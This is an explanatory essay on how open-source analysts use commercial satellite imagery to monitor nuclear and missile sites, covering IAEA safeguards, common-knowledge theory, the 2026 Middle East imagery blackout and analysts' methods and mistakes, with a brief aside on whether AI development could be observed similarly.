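# Open-source intelligence and commercial satellite imagery as shared facts in nonproliferation, and whether AI development could be observed the same way

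## Open-source monitoring and what makes a fact shared

Open-source intelligence is analysis based only on information that anyone can lawfully obtain, such as satellite pictures, customs data, photographs and public records. Since about 2000, analysts outside government have used it to find and monitor nuclear and missile sites, especially in Iran and North Korea. Much of their material is commercial satellite imagery, which means pictures of the ground taken by privately run satellites and sold to customers outside government.

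Such findings are useful to governments as well as the public. Rival governments distrust each other's intelligence, and they often cannot show their own without revealing how they got it. An image that either side could buy avoids both problems, at least in principle. A finding is a shared fact when rival governments both act on it and neither seriously disputes it, even if they never say so. Agreements to limit weapons depend on having some shared facts. Artificial intelligence may create a similar need, because governments that wanted to limit each other's most powerful systems would have to know something about each other's data centres, electricity use and chips. It is easier to judge whether outsiders could supply that knowledge after looking at how they came to supply it about nuclear weapons, and how often published findings have failed to settle anything.

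### What states hide and what inspectors check

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970, recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China. Every other member promises not to make or acquire nuclear weapons, so a member that wants one has a legal reason for secrecy. The practical reason is probably stronger. A weapons programme takes years, during which other governments can cut off its suppliers, impose sanctions or bomb it. Those options become far more dangerous once the weapon exists. Defense One's *Today, Everyone's a Nuclear Spy* recalls the Soviet attempt in 1962 to surprise the United States with missiles already in Cuba, which brought the world close to nuclear war. States that already have nuclear weapons also hide their missiles, since an enemy that knows where a missile is can try to destroy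 it before it is launched.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks nuclear material through inspections and accounting, which are called safeguards. In most countries without nuclear weapons, safeguards cover all nuclear material in peaceful use, and the IAEA has three aims there. The first is to detect the diversion of declared material, meaning its removal from peaceful activities for weapons or for unknown purposes. The second is to detect undeclared production at declared sites. For example, an operator might put uranium targets into a safeguarded reactor and remove them once they contain plutonium. The third is to detect nuclear material or activities anywhere on the state's territory that it has not declared.

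That last aim is by far the hardest, and for a long time the agency gave it less attention. Its inspectors concentrated on sites that governments had declared. In the 1990s, after undeclared nuclear work came to light in several countries, including Iraq, the agency began to ask whether a state's declaration was complete as well as correct. A 1997 model agreement, the Additional Protocol, gave inspectors more information and wider access, from uranium mines to waste sites, in countries that accept it. By 2024, the agency was applying some form of safeguards in 190 states, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. The agency still offers no absolute assurance. It hopes the risk of early detection will deter governments from trying, but concedes that nobody can really measure this effect.

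Most open-source monitoring focuses on enrichment plants, reactors and missile bases. A nuclear weapon needs either highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that most readily sustains a chain reaction. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, fuel for most power reactors 3 to 5 per cent, and weapons uranium typically around 90 per cent. The same type of centrifuge can enrich uranium for reactors or weapons, so even a plant built for civilian purposes worries neighbouring states. Plutonium forms inside reactors when uranium in the fuel absorbs neutrons. Enrichment plants and reactors take years to build and need land, power and staff, so they are easier to observe than warhead design, which a small team can do in an ordinary office. Missile bases fall outside nuclear safeguards, but analysts watch them because a warhead has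 limited military use without a means of delivery, and roads, launch pads and tunnel entrances are hard to hide from above.

### From secret satellites to published pictures

For most of the Cold War the United States and the Soviet Union did not let each other's inspectors near their strategic weapons. Each relied on national technical means, the treaty term for a state's own secret satellites and sensors when it uses them to check what other states do. The first American photographic satellites, in the CORONA programme, began returning film in 1960. By the end of the programme in 1972, as Pabian (2015), in *Commercial Satellite Imagery as an Evolving Open-Source Verification Technology*, recounts, their resolution had improved from about 12 metres to 1.5. (Resolution is the length on the ground that one pixel covers, so a smaller figure means finer detail.)

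That same year, the two governments gave this spying legal protection in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited missile defences. According to the arms control analyst Michael Krepon, Article XII required each side to check compliance by its own technical means, and barred it from interfering with the other's or using "deliberate concealment measures" to defeat them. Neither side had to change its existing construction practices. The negotiators never defined the protected means. In *Public and National Technical Means in the Digital Age*, Ulrich, Bidwell and colleagues describe this vagueness as intentional, because it left room for methods that neither side wanted to list.

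Later treaties repeated the rule, including New START, the last arms control agreement between the United States and Russia. New START expired on 5 February 2026 (RUSI, *New START Expiry*, 2026), and its promise of non-interference lapsed with it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* warns that analysts who find an early-warning satellite blinded may now suspect that an attack has begun.

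These treaties protected the cameras, but the pictures stayed secret. A government that suspected a violation could take it to the Standing Consultative Commission, a joint body that met in private. Allies, legislators and the public mostly had to accept or reject an official's word. Even inside the American government, analysts had to interpret the evidence for policymakers. Pabian describes analysts who examined film on light tables, then had perspective drawings and hand-built models made so that policymakers could see what the analysts saw.

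Commercial satellites ended this near-monopoly. Images with one-metre resolution went on sale at the end of 1999. A safeguards specialist says in training material from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory that an analyst with that much detail can start to judge what nuclear work a site could support. Outsiders soon tried this, and by the end of 2002 one small institute had published pictures of Iran's unfinished enrichment plant at Natanz.

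That was the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington group led by the physicist David Albright that specialises in enrichment and the trade that supplies it. 38 North, a publication of the Stimson Center in Washington, follows North Korea's nuclear and missile sites. So does Beyond Parallel, a project of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), which in 2018 announced a research partnership with the US government's imagery agency. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, in Monterey, California, combines satellite images with 3-D models and the photographs and films that governments release as propaganda. The Federation of American Scientists, which veterans of the wartime atomic bomb project founded in 1945, is best known for its estimates of how many warheads each country has. *Defense One*'s essay counts 17 major groups or players that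 track illicit nuclear activity, in a field that ranges from former weapons inspectors to a coin dealer in Tennessee who spends nights mapping North Korea.

The IAEA also became a customer, and in 2001 it set up a Satellite Imagery Analysis Unit. According to Pabian, the unit was meant to give the agency an independent capability. Independence matters because an agency that answers to all its member states is in a weak position if its evidence comes from the secret satellites of one of them. The unit's analysts use the images to check what states declare, prepare inspections and look for undeclared work. They rely on them most where inspectors cannot go, such as in North Korea (Quevenco, 2016, *Completing the picture*). Albright, Burkhard and Lach (2018) report in *Commercial Satellite Imagery Analysis for Countering Nuclear Proliferation* that imagery analysis by private groups has also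 helped the agency build its case for inspecting suspect sites. They are describing their own institute's record, so they may overstate its contribution.

Ulrich and colleagues distinguish monitoring, the gathering of relevant information, from verification, the political judgement on whether a state has complied and how much it matters. Anyone who can buy satellite images can now do some monitoring, but Ulrich and colleagues argue that verification still belongs to the governments that signed the agreement.

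### Knowing, and knowing that the other side knows

Publishing a satellite image can matter even when intelligence services already have better ones, because it can turn what philosophers and economists call mutual knowledge into common knowledge. A fact is mutual knowledge when everyone in a group knows it. It is common knowledge when, in addition, everyone knows that everyone knows it, everyone knows *that*, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of a class in which each student has privately learned that the teacher will be late, and may think she is the only one who knows. Once one student says it aloud, each student also knows that the others know, though nobody has learned anything new about the teacher.

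The difference affects what states can do together. Suppose a third country is secretly building an enrichment plant that two rivals, A and B, both want closed. If they press the country together, they succeed and each gains 2. If only one presses, it fails, makes an enemy and loses 3. A state that waits gains and loses nothing. A can therefore expect to gain from pressing only if the probability *p* that B will also press satisfies 2*p* − 3(1 − *p*) > 0, or *p* > 0.6.

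Now suppose that both governments' spy satellites have photographed the plant and that both keep the pictures secret. A knows about the plant but thinks there is only a 50% chance that B does. Even if B were sure to act on such a picture, A's expected payoff from acting would be 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 3 = −0.5, so A waits. B reasons the same way and waits too, so the plant gets built even though both governments know about it and would like to stop it.

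Giving A a little more secret knowledge does not help. Suppose a spy in B's defence ministry tells A that B has the picture. A now knows that B knows. But B is unaware of the leak, still gives even odds that A does not have the picture, and still waits. A can work this out, so A waits too.

Then a research institute publishes a commercial image of the plant, and newspapers in both capitals print it. Neither government learns anything new about the plant, but each can now be sure that the other has seen the evidence and knows that both have seen it. Joint pressure becomes a reasonable choice for each government if it expects the other to join in. But if each expects the other to do nothing, doing nothing is still reasonable, so publication removes only one of the obstacles to cooperation.

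A could sometimes tell B privately, and if B believed the message, it would achieve much of what a public report would. But the best proof A can offer is a secret picture that would show B how good A's satellites are. Analysts who never had access to secrets can show their evidence without revealing any. Ulrich and colleagues note that governments can more easily share unclassified work of this kind with allies "and even adversaries".

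Two people have common knowledge of a fact when each knows it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis argued that people with finite minds can have common knowledge if some public state of affairs, which he called a basis, meets three conditions: everyone has reason to believe that it holds, it gives everyone reason to believe that the others have reason to believe this too, and it indicates the fact to everyone. Aumann's *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) defined common knowledge mathematically and observed that a single event can produce it. If two people are present when something happens and see each other there, they have common knowledge of it.

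A picture on a front page easily meets the first two conditions, but often not the last when the viewers are rivals, because what a picture indicates depends on the viewer's "inductive standards and background information". Lewis assumed that people share these, and hostile governments often share neither. He also came to regret the term "common knowledge", since his conditions don't guarantee that the belief is true, and a mistaken reading of an image can spread in the same way as a correct one.

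### Existence, function and compliance

How much rivals must have in common to agree on a finding depends on the kind of finding. Suppose analysts publish images of a large new hall with heavy power lines and a double fence, in the desert of a country that belongs to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They might claim only that the hall is there and that work on it began last spring (an existence claim). They might also claim that it is an enrichment plant (a function claim), or that the country has broken its safeguards agreement by building it (a compliance claim).

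Governments seldom have much basis for disputing that the hall exists. Any of them can buy another image, from a different company if they distrust the first, and a building that size cannot be moved before the next satellite passes. The country that owns the hall may refuse to comment, but a flat denial would damage its credibility on other matters.

Function has to be inferred, and Aumann's paper helps to show why people who have seen the same evidence can infer different things. He proved that if two people start from the same prior probabilities, and their final estimates are common knowledge, those estimates must be equal. Common knowledge is a strict condition. In one of his examples, two people estimate the same event at 1/2 and 1/3 and know each other's figures, but they still differ because one of them cannot be sure that the other knows hers. Even with common knowledge, agreement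 is guaranteed only if the priors match, and rival governments rarely share priors. If two governments both judge the fence and the power lines three times as likely at an enrichment plant as at an ordinary factory, one that began at 50 per cent moves to 75 per cent, while one that began at 10 per cent moves only to 25. Neither has made an error, and they could still disagree after publishing their figures, even if they trusted each other's honesty completely.

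Whether a state is complying depends on its obligations as well as on what it has built. Under the IAEA's definition, a facility counts as undeclared only if the state had a duty to report it and did not. A state might therefore admit that a hall seen in satellite images will hold centrifuges and still insist that its agreement did not yet require it to say so. Its allies may accept that reading because they like the state, or because a finding of noncompliance would commit them to sanctions they do not want. More images would not settle the dispute, which is about what the agreement requires and what consequences should follow.

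The superpowers had such a quarrel over a radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, which American satellites found in 1983. Nobody doubted that the radar existed, but the two sides disagreed about its purpose. Moscow said it was for tracking objects in space, which the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed. Washington said it was an early-warning radar, which the treaty permitted only on the edge of a country's territory and facing outward. Five years later they still disagreed, and American delegates had secret instructions, since published in the US State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1981–1988, Volume XLIV, Part 1*, to seek Soviet agreement to dismantle the radar. The Soviet government conceded the violation only in 1989, after its relations with the United States had changed considerably.

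## Where satellite images come from and who can withhold them

A government can check one satellite image against another only if a company has taken the second image and is willing to sell it. In 2026 the US government persuaded one of the largest satellite companies to stop selling images of most of the Middle East.

### From an order to an archive

A commercial image often begins with tasking. A customer sends a company the coordinates of a site, a range of dates and the most cloud it will accept, and the company schedules a satellite to photograph the site on a coming pass. The satellite sends the data to a ground station. The company then corrects the image for terrain and viewing angle, delivers it and keeps a copy in its archive, where other customers can usually buy it for less. Archives are very important to analysts because, by the time a building starts to look suspicious, a satellite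 has probably already photographed the site for a customer interested in something else.

Satellite companies take some pictures without waiting for an order. Columbia Journalism Review's *Blind Spots* (2026) describes Planet Labs, a San Francisco company with more than 200 satellites, as able to photograph most of the world's land once a day, so its customers can look back at places nobody thought to watch. Vantor (formerly Maxar) and the European company Airbus have fewer satellites with sharper cameras, and mostly aim them where customers ask. According to the OECD, the US Geological Survey counted 472 Earth observation satellites in 2024, and private operators ran 270 of them.

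A small research group can afford satellite images. Airbus charges in the low hundreds of dollars for a single image, and the European Union's Copernicus programme gives away images from its Sentinel satellites. Regular monitoring costs more. At $300 each, weekly images of one site cost $15,600 a year, and new images at the highest resolution usually cost more than archived ones.

A government that wants to keep a picture from the public can buy up a satellite's time so that nobody else can place an order, or get the company to blur the picture, delay its release or refuse certain customers. A delayed picture may still come out later, unlike one that was never taken.

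### What the sensors can show

Most published images are optical, meaning the camera records reflected sunlight, much as an ordinary camera does. The table shows how many pixels a car and a modest industrial hall would fill at three common levels of detail.

| Resolution | Typical source | Usual interval between images | Car, 4.5 × 1.8 m | Hall, 60 × 20 m |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 m | Sentinel-2, free | About five days | Less than a tenth of a pixel | 12 pixels |
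| 3 m | Planet's daily fleet | About one day | About one pixel | About 130 pixels |
| 30 cm | Vantor, Airbus | Depends on orders | 90 pixels | About 13,000 pixels |

At a resolution of 10 metres, an analyst can see that someone has cleared a field, or built or burned down a large hall. Christoph Koettl, who investigates images for the *New York Times*, says in *Concerns after satellite provider restricts Iran images following US pressure* that he cannot make out vehicles in the 10-metre European pictures. At 3 metres, roads, earth heaps and the progress of construction become clear, but a car is still a dot. At 30 centimetres, an analyst can tell cars from trucks, count the larger fans on a roof and often trace a fence by its shadow. A commercial camera designed for 10-centimetre detail went into orbit in March 2025, but optical cameras cannot see through a roof at any resolution.

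Cameras that capture more detail cover less ground. A tenfold improvement in resolution means a hundred times as many pixels for the same area, so the sharpest cameras photograph a strip only about a dozen kilometres wide, compared with 290 kilometres for Sentinel-2. Sentinel-2 also records infrared bands, in which burnt ground stands out from bare soil.

Radar satellites send out their own microwave pulses and record the echoes, so they work at night and through cloud. In 2023 a commercial operator released a radar image with 16-centimetre detail. Radar is good at revealing changes, such as a building collapsing between two passes, because they alter the echo. The investigative group Bellingcat used this method with free Sentinel-1 radar data to map damage across Iran and the Gulf. But a radar image looks little like a photograph, so a sceptical official or newspaper reader has to trust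 the specialist who interprets it.

Thermal sensors record the heat that surfaces give off. They can suggest whether a plant is running, so analysts also use them on data centres. Their images are much coarser than optical ones. The thermal bands on the American Landsat satellites have a resolution of 100 metres, so one pixel covers more ground than a football pitch, and a small hot roof blends into its cooler surroundings.

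### American control over American satellites

Since 1992, every American company that operates an imaging satellite has needed a licence from the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). The licence lets the government order the company to withhold images for national security reasons, a power known as shutter control. According to Columbia Journalism Review, such an order largely avoids a press-freedom challenge under the First Amendment because it applies to a satellite company rather than a publisher.

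No administration has formally used this power, perhaps because other methods have been easier. When the war in Afghanistan began in October 2001, only one commercial satellite could photograph the country at high resolution, so the Pentagon was able to keep those images off the market by buying all the satellite's available time there.

By 2020 many other companies sold satellite images, and American rules began to reflect this. The Kyl-Bingaman Amendment limits the detail in American companies' images of Israel to what foreign companies sell. It is unusual for a country to protect another country's territory in this way (Michigan Public, 2023). The Office of Space Commerce's *New Limits on Satellite Imaging of Israel* reports that in July 2020 the Commerce Department found that foreign companies routinely offered images of Israel at 0.4 metres, and lowered the American limit from 2 metres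 to match. KeepTrack, a satellite-tracking website, counts twelve competing companies in eight countries. New licensing rules in 2020 also acknowledged that foreign satellites could produce much of the same data, and said that any restriction should cover the "smallest area" for the "shortest period necessary".

Informal limits on images continued. Planet and Maxar both restricted or delayed images of Gaza after the war there began in October 2023. In 2025 President Trump paused intelligence sharing and aid to Ukraine, and the government temporarily cut off Ukraine's access to unclassified commercial images that it had paid for. The Ukrainian army lost these images even though the government had only stopped sharing what it had bought. In response, some other governments asked companies such as Vantor about building satellite systems of their own.

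### The blackout of 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran struck back at Israel and American bases in the Gulf. In the first days, commercial images repeatedly showed events before officials described them. CNN published a picture of smoke rising from an operations centre in Kuwait, where an Iranian drone had killed six American service members, before the Pentagon gave details of the strike. Several newsrooms used videos and Planet's images to show that an American missile had probably hit a school in the Iranian town of Minab, where about 175 people died. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, replied that open-source work was "not the place to determine what did or did not happen", according to GIJN's *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists' Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026). News organisations later reported that an American military inquiry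 had also found the United States responsible.

On 6 March Planet said it would hold back new images of the Gulf states and nearby conflict zones for 96 hours. An Agence France-Presse report in Al-Monitor (2026) noted that customers normally got new images almost immediately. Within a week, Planet lengthened the delay to 14 days and extended it to all of Iran and to allied bases. CBS News' *Satellite companies curb access to Mideast imagery* describes a customer notice of 9 March, while *Columbia Journalism Review* dates the change to 11 March. Planet had consulted experts in and out of government, but its spokesperson said in The Spokesman-Review's *Satellite companies restrict access to Middle East imagery amid Iran war* that no government had required the delay.

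Planet went much further on 4 April. Shakil (2026), in *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images*, reported that the company told customers it would comply with a US government request for all satellite imagery providers to withhold pictures of the region indefinitely. The hold applied to images taken since 9 March, including almost two weeks of pictures that had already cleared the 14-day delay. Planet would still release some images case by case, for urgent needs or in the public interest. When BBC journalists checked Planet's portal, the restriction seemed to cover most of the Middle East, including Iraq, Lebanon, Israel and Gaza. Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation told Gohd (2026), in *'It probably will start a precedent'*, that this appeared to be the first time images of such a large region had been withheld.

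Under a separate policy, Vantor had for years restricted images of American bases, and it reserved the right to limit who could order new images or buy old ones of areas where allied forces were operating or under attack. Vantor said the US government had not contacted it about Iran, but a *Washington Post* investigation listed it among the companies that had complied with American requests. The investigation also ran in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *Iran has hit far more U.S. military assets than reported* (2026).

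The two accounts may be closer than they look. Bill Greer, who used to work at Maxar, told the BBC that when a company's largest customer also regulates it, "the line between voluntary and involuntary gets very thin". According to a *New York Times* investigation summarised in *США ограничивают доступ к спутниковым снимкам Ирана и зон конфликта* (Rudich, 2026), American defence and intelligence work brings in as much as 59 per cent of revenue at some operators. A company that depends this heavily on the government may withhold images without a formal order.

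Images began to return in early July. On 5 July SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026) reported that Planet had restored its supply of Middle East images, and the same day Israel National News' *Satellite photos show scope of damage to Iran* (2026) described newly released Planet pictures of wrecked Iranian military sites. The recovery was uneven, and a few days later Rudich listed gaps as far away as Cyprus, Crete, Djibouti and an air base in California. In October the reseller Apollo Mapping told its customers that the zones where it could not deliver sharp images had shrunk significantly in recent weeks, as tensions eased (*Update On Global Security Zones & Data Delivery Options*).

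When news reports in November gave the impression of a new blackout, the limits on Middle East imagery had already lasted for much of the year and Planet had partly lifted them, according to Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026). Abdel-Ghani's *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (2026) described "new pressures" on the companies, citing the same *New York Times* opinion piece that Militarnyi covered, by the analyst Ollie Ballinger and the journalist Zach Toombs. The more important news may have been that the House Intelligence Committee had asked the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence for a new plan to regulate satellite companies with government contracts, which could turn informal pressure into firmer limits.

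### Whether a two-week delay was enough

Withholding images has a clear military purpose. Todd Harrison, a former Air Force captain at the American Enterprise Institute, told the BBC that Iran had few capable satellites of its own, and that Western pictures would be "enormously valuable" to it for choosing targets and checking whether its strikes had worked. Fresh images matter most for things that move, such as aircraft and missile batteries, because these may be somewhere else by the next day.

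Critics mostly accept this, so they object less to a short delay. Sam Lair of the James Martin Center thinks two weeks "solves the targeting problem". He guesses that embarrassment explains the indefinite hold, because open-source work had revealed things about the war that the government did not want people to see. Samson also thought the hold would affect what the American public understood more than what happened on the battlefield.

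Lair somewhat overstates what a two-week delay can do. Iran destroyed an American E-3 radar plane in Saudi Arabia after crews had repeatedly parked it in the same unprotected place, a habit that even two-week-old pictures could have revealed. An attacker can also use an old picture to see that it missed a fixed radar and should fire again. But neither point justifies an indefinite hold on pictures of places such as Gaza and southern Lebanon. *Columbia Journalism Review* found no evidence that Iran had used pictures from any American seller, and Iran clearly had other sources. The hold probably hindered outside researchers far more than it hindered Iran.

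How much the delays hurt analysts depended on what they were studying. Benjamin Strick, an open-source investigator, says that the first one to three days after a strike matter most, while governments are still arguing about what happened. A two-week delay is a nuisance for someone following the construction of a reactor, which takes years. An indefinite hold is worse, even for slow work, because some evidence is visible only briefly. A line of trucks may stand outside a tunnel for a single afternoon, and an analyst who first sees it four months later cannot prompt inspectors to visit while there is still something to find.

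### Counting damage with Iranian pictures

While Planet was withholding its images, many of the sharpest public pictures of damaged American bases came from Iranian state-affiliated news agencies, which had been posting them on social media since the start of the war. The *Washington Post* used them for one of the first broad public counts of the damage.

The *Post*'s reporters began with 128 Iranian images and checked that each showed the place named in its caption. They then looked for the same damage in Sentinel-2 pictures, using several spectral bands, and in sharper Planet pictures where they could get them, mostly from before the cut-off. They confirmed 109 of the images and left out the other 19, for which the comparison with Sentinel-2 was inconclusive. They found no sign that Iran had manipulated any of the pictures. In a separate search of Planet's archive, they found ten damaged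 structures that did not appear in Iran's images. In total, they counted 217 structures and 11 pieces of equipment damaged or destroyed at 15 American military sites, far more than the US government had acknowledged.

The reporters counted cautiously. Where Iran's image was the only sharp one they had, they counted one structure even if it seemed to show several hits. Lair and William Goodhind, of the research project Contested Ground, reviewed the analysis.

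The method worked because Iran had no control over the European satellite. If Iran had painted a crater onto a picture of an intact hangar, Sentinel-2 would have shown the hangar unchanged. The check is less reliable for small objects. A hangar 60 metres long spans six Sentinel-2 pixels, but a truck is smaller than one pixel, so a forger could add a burnt truck with little risk of being caught. The *Post* could be confident that the pictures showed the right places and that large structures had changed, but less confident about small details in pictures it could compare only with Sentinel-2. The pictures needed checking. Amir Farhand, who founded an Australian mapping platform, told the BBC of "a massive spike in fake satellite imagery" during the war.

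Genuine images can still mislead, because the adversary chose which ones to publish. Mark Cancian, a retired Marine colonel who reviewed the Iranian images for the *Post*, called the attacks precise and noted the absence of "random craters indicating misses". He may be right, but the images are weak evidence of precision, since Iran had a strong incentive to leave out its misses. The count is best read as a minimum for the damage to bases, and it can't be used to calculate Iran's success rate.

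It also doesn't settle how much the damage mattered. Some strikes may have hit buildings that American troops had already left. Cancian also pointed out that commanders sometimes let a missile hit an unimportant target to save interceptors. US Central Command declined to address the detailed findings, and its spokesperson objected to experts' description of the damage as extensive. The two sides could therefore agree that a hangar was in ruins and still disagree about who was winning, just as they might agree that a new hangar had been built but disagree about its purpose.

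In July, after an Iranian attack killed four American soldiers at an air base in Jordan, the *New York Times* similarly cited Iranian satellite images that showed damage to at least 20 structures there, *The Jerusalem Post* reported.

### Suppliers outside American control

The war also showed how much of the satellite image market the United States can no longer control. On 8 May it imposed sanctions on three Chinese companies it accused of supplying Iran with satellite images. According to the *Financial Times*, one of them had built and launched a satellite that Iran acquired in 2024. Another, MizarVision, had published pictures of American military activity during the war. Kevin O'Connell, a former director of the US Office of Space Commerce, says that once American companies stopped supplying images, competitors, including Chinese ones, quickly offered pictures of the same places. Ukraine's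 president, Volodymyr Zelensky, says that Russia has also given Iran satellite observations of Gulf states and American bases (The Straits Times' *Russian satellites helping Iran direct strikes in Middle East, says Ukraine's Zelensky* (2026)). Zelensky has an interest in saying so, but the *Washington Post* had already reported that Russia was giving Iran intelligence for targeting American forces.

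Journalists also bought images from Airbus and from resellers in Germany, South Korea and Australia, and relied heavily on the free Sentinel data. But European supply may not be fully independent of Washington. Kelevitch (2026), in *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence*, writes that by 13 July the European Union's export-control system had delayed images of the Gulf of Oman after a formal American request. If so, American influence reaches some companies that do not need an American licence.

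Several governments have acquired their own satellites. Pakistan launched five in 16 months, two of them in 2026. Turkey has an optical satellite with a resolution of 0.7 metres. The United Arab Emirates has five radar satellites with a resolution of 25 centimetres, which became fully operational in June. Kelevitch argues that these countries have mostly exchanged one dependence for another. The Emirati satellites came out of a partnership with the Finnish company Iceye, French and Italian companies built Turkey's sharpest satellite, and Pakistan launches all its satellites from China. Germany instead bought dedicated satellite time for its civil agencies from Planet, with the data hosted in Europe (Planet Labs' *Planet Awarded Landmark German Federal Contract* (2026)). This should give German officials steadier access, although they will still depend on an American company.

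These new satellites help outside analysts only if their owners sell or publish the images. A government that pays for its own satellite may keep the images to itself, as the superpowers did during the Cold War. Greer has since co-founded Common Space, a nonprofit that wants to fly a satellite for journalists and humanitarian groups, but it still has to raise the money and find a country outside American control to host it.

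## How analysts identify a facility and how they go wrong

An analyst who has an image of a building still has to work out what it is for. Analysts usually start with a tip, make several rounds of comparisons, and then publish a finding. This method has exposed nuclear plants, but it has also led people to mistake a textile factory for an enrichment plant and to overestimate a reactor's power more than tenfold.

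### From a tip to a published finding

A tip about a possible facility may come from a defector's story, a news report or a patch of cleared ground in a free satellite image. Krawec (2025), in *A Guide to Satellite Imagery Analysis for the Nuclear Age*, advises analysts to watch free images for large changes and to buy high-resolution images only of places that have changed. Analysts call this tipping and cueing.

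The next task is geolocation, or finding the exact place on a map. In October 2014 Iranian media reported that the head of the country's atomic energy organisation had visited a nuclear waste store under construction near the town of Anarak. Pabian recounts that a quick Google Earth search around the town turned up a likely site, with a 75-by-25-metre structure and a newly paved road. Older images showed that work had begun by October 2011. One company's archive held several images centred on the site from early 2014 onwards, so another customer had probably noticed it months before the news report. Pabian still called the site only a possible waste store.

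Older images can also show what a roof now hides. China is building two CFR-600 fast reactors on its coast, and an image from September 2022 shows the outline of a reactor vessel inside an unfinished building there. Krawec used the image as evidence that the building houses a reactor. Frequent images reveal routines. For *Detection via Persistence*, Haddal, Ohlinger and colleagues obtained six images of an industrial building site within 25 hours in May 2018, enough to suggest when workers arrived and left. But fewer than 50 images contained thousands of changes, and the team could analyse only a fraction of those changes.

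Analysts then look for signatures, the visible or measurable features that point to a particular kind of facility. Nuclear and coal-fired power stations both have generator halls, cooling systems and power lines, but only the coal station has black piles of coal and large conveyors. Most satellite images are taken from almost straight above, so analysts also use shadows to judge an object's shape. Pabian notes that the Gateway Arch in St Louis would be almost impossible to recognise from that angle without its shadow.

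Photographs from the ground show doors, windows and machinery that analysts can't see in satellite images, but matching a photograph to a building may prove little about where it was taken. Open Nuclear Network's *Institutions Relevant to Ballistic Missile Development in Myanmar* compares online photographs of a missile assembly hall with satellite images of an arms factory and finds six halls there that fit. It treats this as weak evidence because identical halls stand at other suspected sites.

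An analyst also has to consider what other buildings could look like the suspected facility. Suppose that one in a hundred large, fenced industrial halls in a country holds centrifuges, and that 90 per cent of centrifuge halls have a certain set of features, but so do 5 per cent of ordinary factories. Among 10,000 halls, 90 of the 100 centrifuge halls and 495 of the 9,900 factories would have the features. A hall with these features would therefore have only about a 15 per cent chance of holding centrifuges.

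Lewis, in *Commercial Satellite Imagery*, recalls that in 2009 a former IAEA official mistook a textile factory in north-east Syria for a centrifuge plant identical to one that the Pakistani nuclear smuggler A. Q. Khan had supplied to Libya. According to the Monterey Institute of International Studies (2011), its researcher Tamara Patton showed that photographs on the factory's website matched a 3-D model she had built from satellite images. She also found signs of the building in images from 1984, long before Khan dealt with Syria. A German journalist later interviewed the engineer who had built the factory. Near Shiraz in Iran, the round concrete foundation of a 30-storey hotel looked much like the early stages of a reactor.

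Analysts are supposed to say how sure they are when they publish. Pabian's scale runs from "suspect" through "possible" to "probable", and he warns that readers will treat a finding as certain if it lacks such a word. Krawec also asks for the date and source of every image, which lets others check the work.

### Plants, reactors and missile bases from above

A centrifuge plant needs steady electricity, cooling, ventilation and truck access for deliveries of heavy canisters of uranium hexafluoride, the compound that centrifuges enrich. It also needs a lot of room around the centrifuges for control systems and for autoclaves, which heat the canisters to release the gas. Many ordinary factories have most of these features, so analysts give more weight to the combination than to any one of them.

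Some governments put such plants underground. On flat land, builders usually dig a large pit, put up the building inside it and cover it with earth, as Iran did at Natanz. This method is called cut-and-cover. A satellite can photograph the open pit for months, and the disturbed ground for longer. Builders can instead tunnel into a mountain, as Iran did near Qom, but they then need entrances and somewhere to put the rock.

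Builders can disguise much of the rest. At Natanz, Pabian writes, Iran buried the utility connections, enclosed the substation in what looked like a workshop and hid the vehicle entrance inside a false warehouse. The absence of a power line is therefore weak evidence that a site is innocent, much weaker than the absence of any digging in images that cover the right years.

A reactor usually has a heavy concrete building, a tall ventilation stack and a way to get rid of heat, but the details depend on the design. The CFR-600 uses liquid sodium as a coolant, so its stack is unlikely to give off visible steam, and Krawec warns that a missing plume does not mean the reactor is off. She judged that at least one reactor was running, partly because water was flowing from the site into the sea in May 2025. Pumps can also produce such a flow during tests, but her judgement agrees with earlier reports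 that the first unit had started. The reactor that Syria built at Al Kibar had far fewer visible signs because it was largely below ground level, inside a false shell that resembled one of the old Byzantine forts nearby.

At a base for mobile missiles, analysts measure the roads and doors, because a long launcher has to get in, turn and get out. In *No, China Does Not Have 3,000 Nuclear Weapons*, Kristensen tested a claim that a valley near Kunming hid launchers for China's DF-31 missile. He laid a picture of a launcher over the satellite image and found that the roads and tunnel entrances were too narrow. The place looked more like an ammunition depot. A similar test showed that what an Israeli television station thought was a giant Iranian rocket was a lift. Lewis explains in *Computer Aided Modeling* that the object stood on the wrong side of the gantry, the movable tower that surrounds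 a rocket before launch.

### The suspected centrifuge plant at Matiran

In February 2015, while Iran was negotiating limits on its nuclear programme, an exiled opposition group said it had discovered a secret enrichment site in the suburbs of Tehran (AFP's *Iran opposition unveils secret Tehran nuclear site* (2015)). The site belonged to Matiran, a company that makes passports and identity cards. The group said Iran had built four narrow halls beneath it between 2004 and 2008, and the group released a photograph of a lead-lined door.

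The claim was specific enough to test. The ground is flat, so the builders would normally have used cut-and-cover, which requires digging an open pit. Jeffrey Lewis, in *Overview*, counted 30 images of the site on Google Earth, seven of them from the years of the supposed construction. None showed a pit. A pit could have been dug and filled in during the gaps of several months between those seven images, but it would have left traces. The best evidence against the claim is that Baxter (2015), in *Background on False Lavizan-3 Story*, found that the ground had been untouched since 2004.

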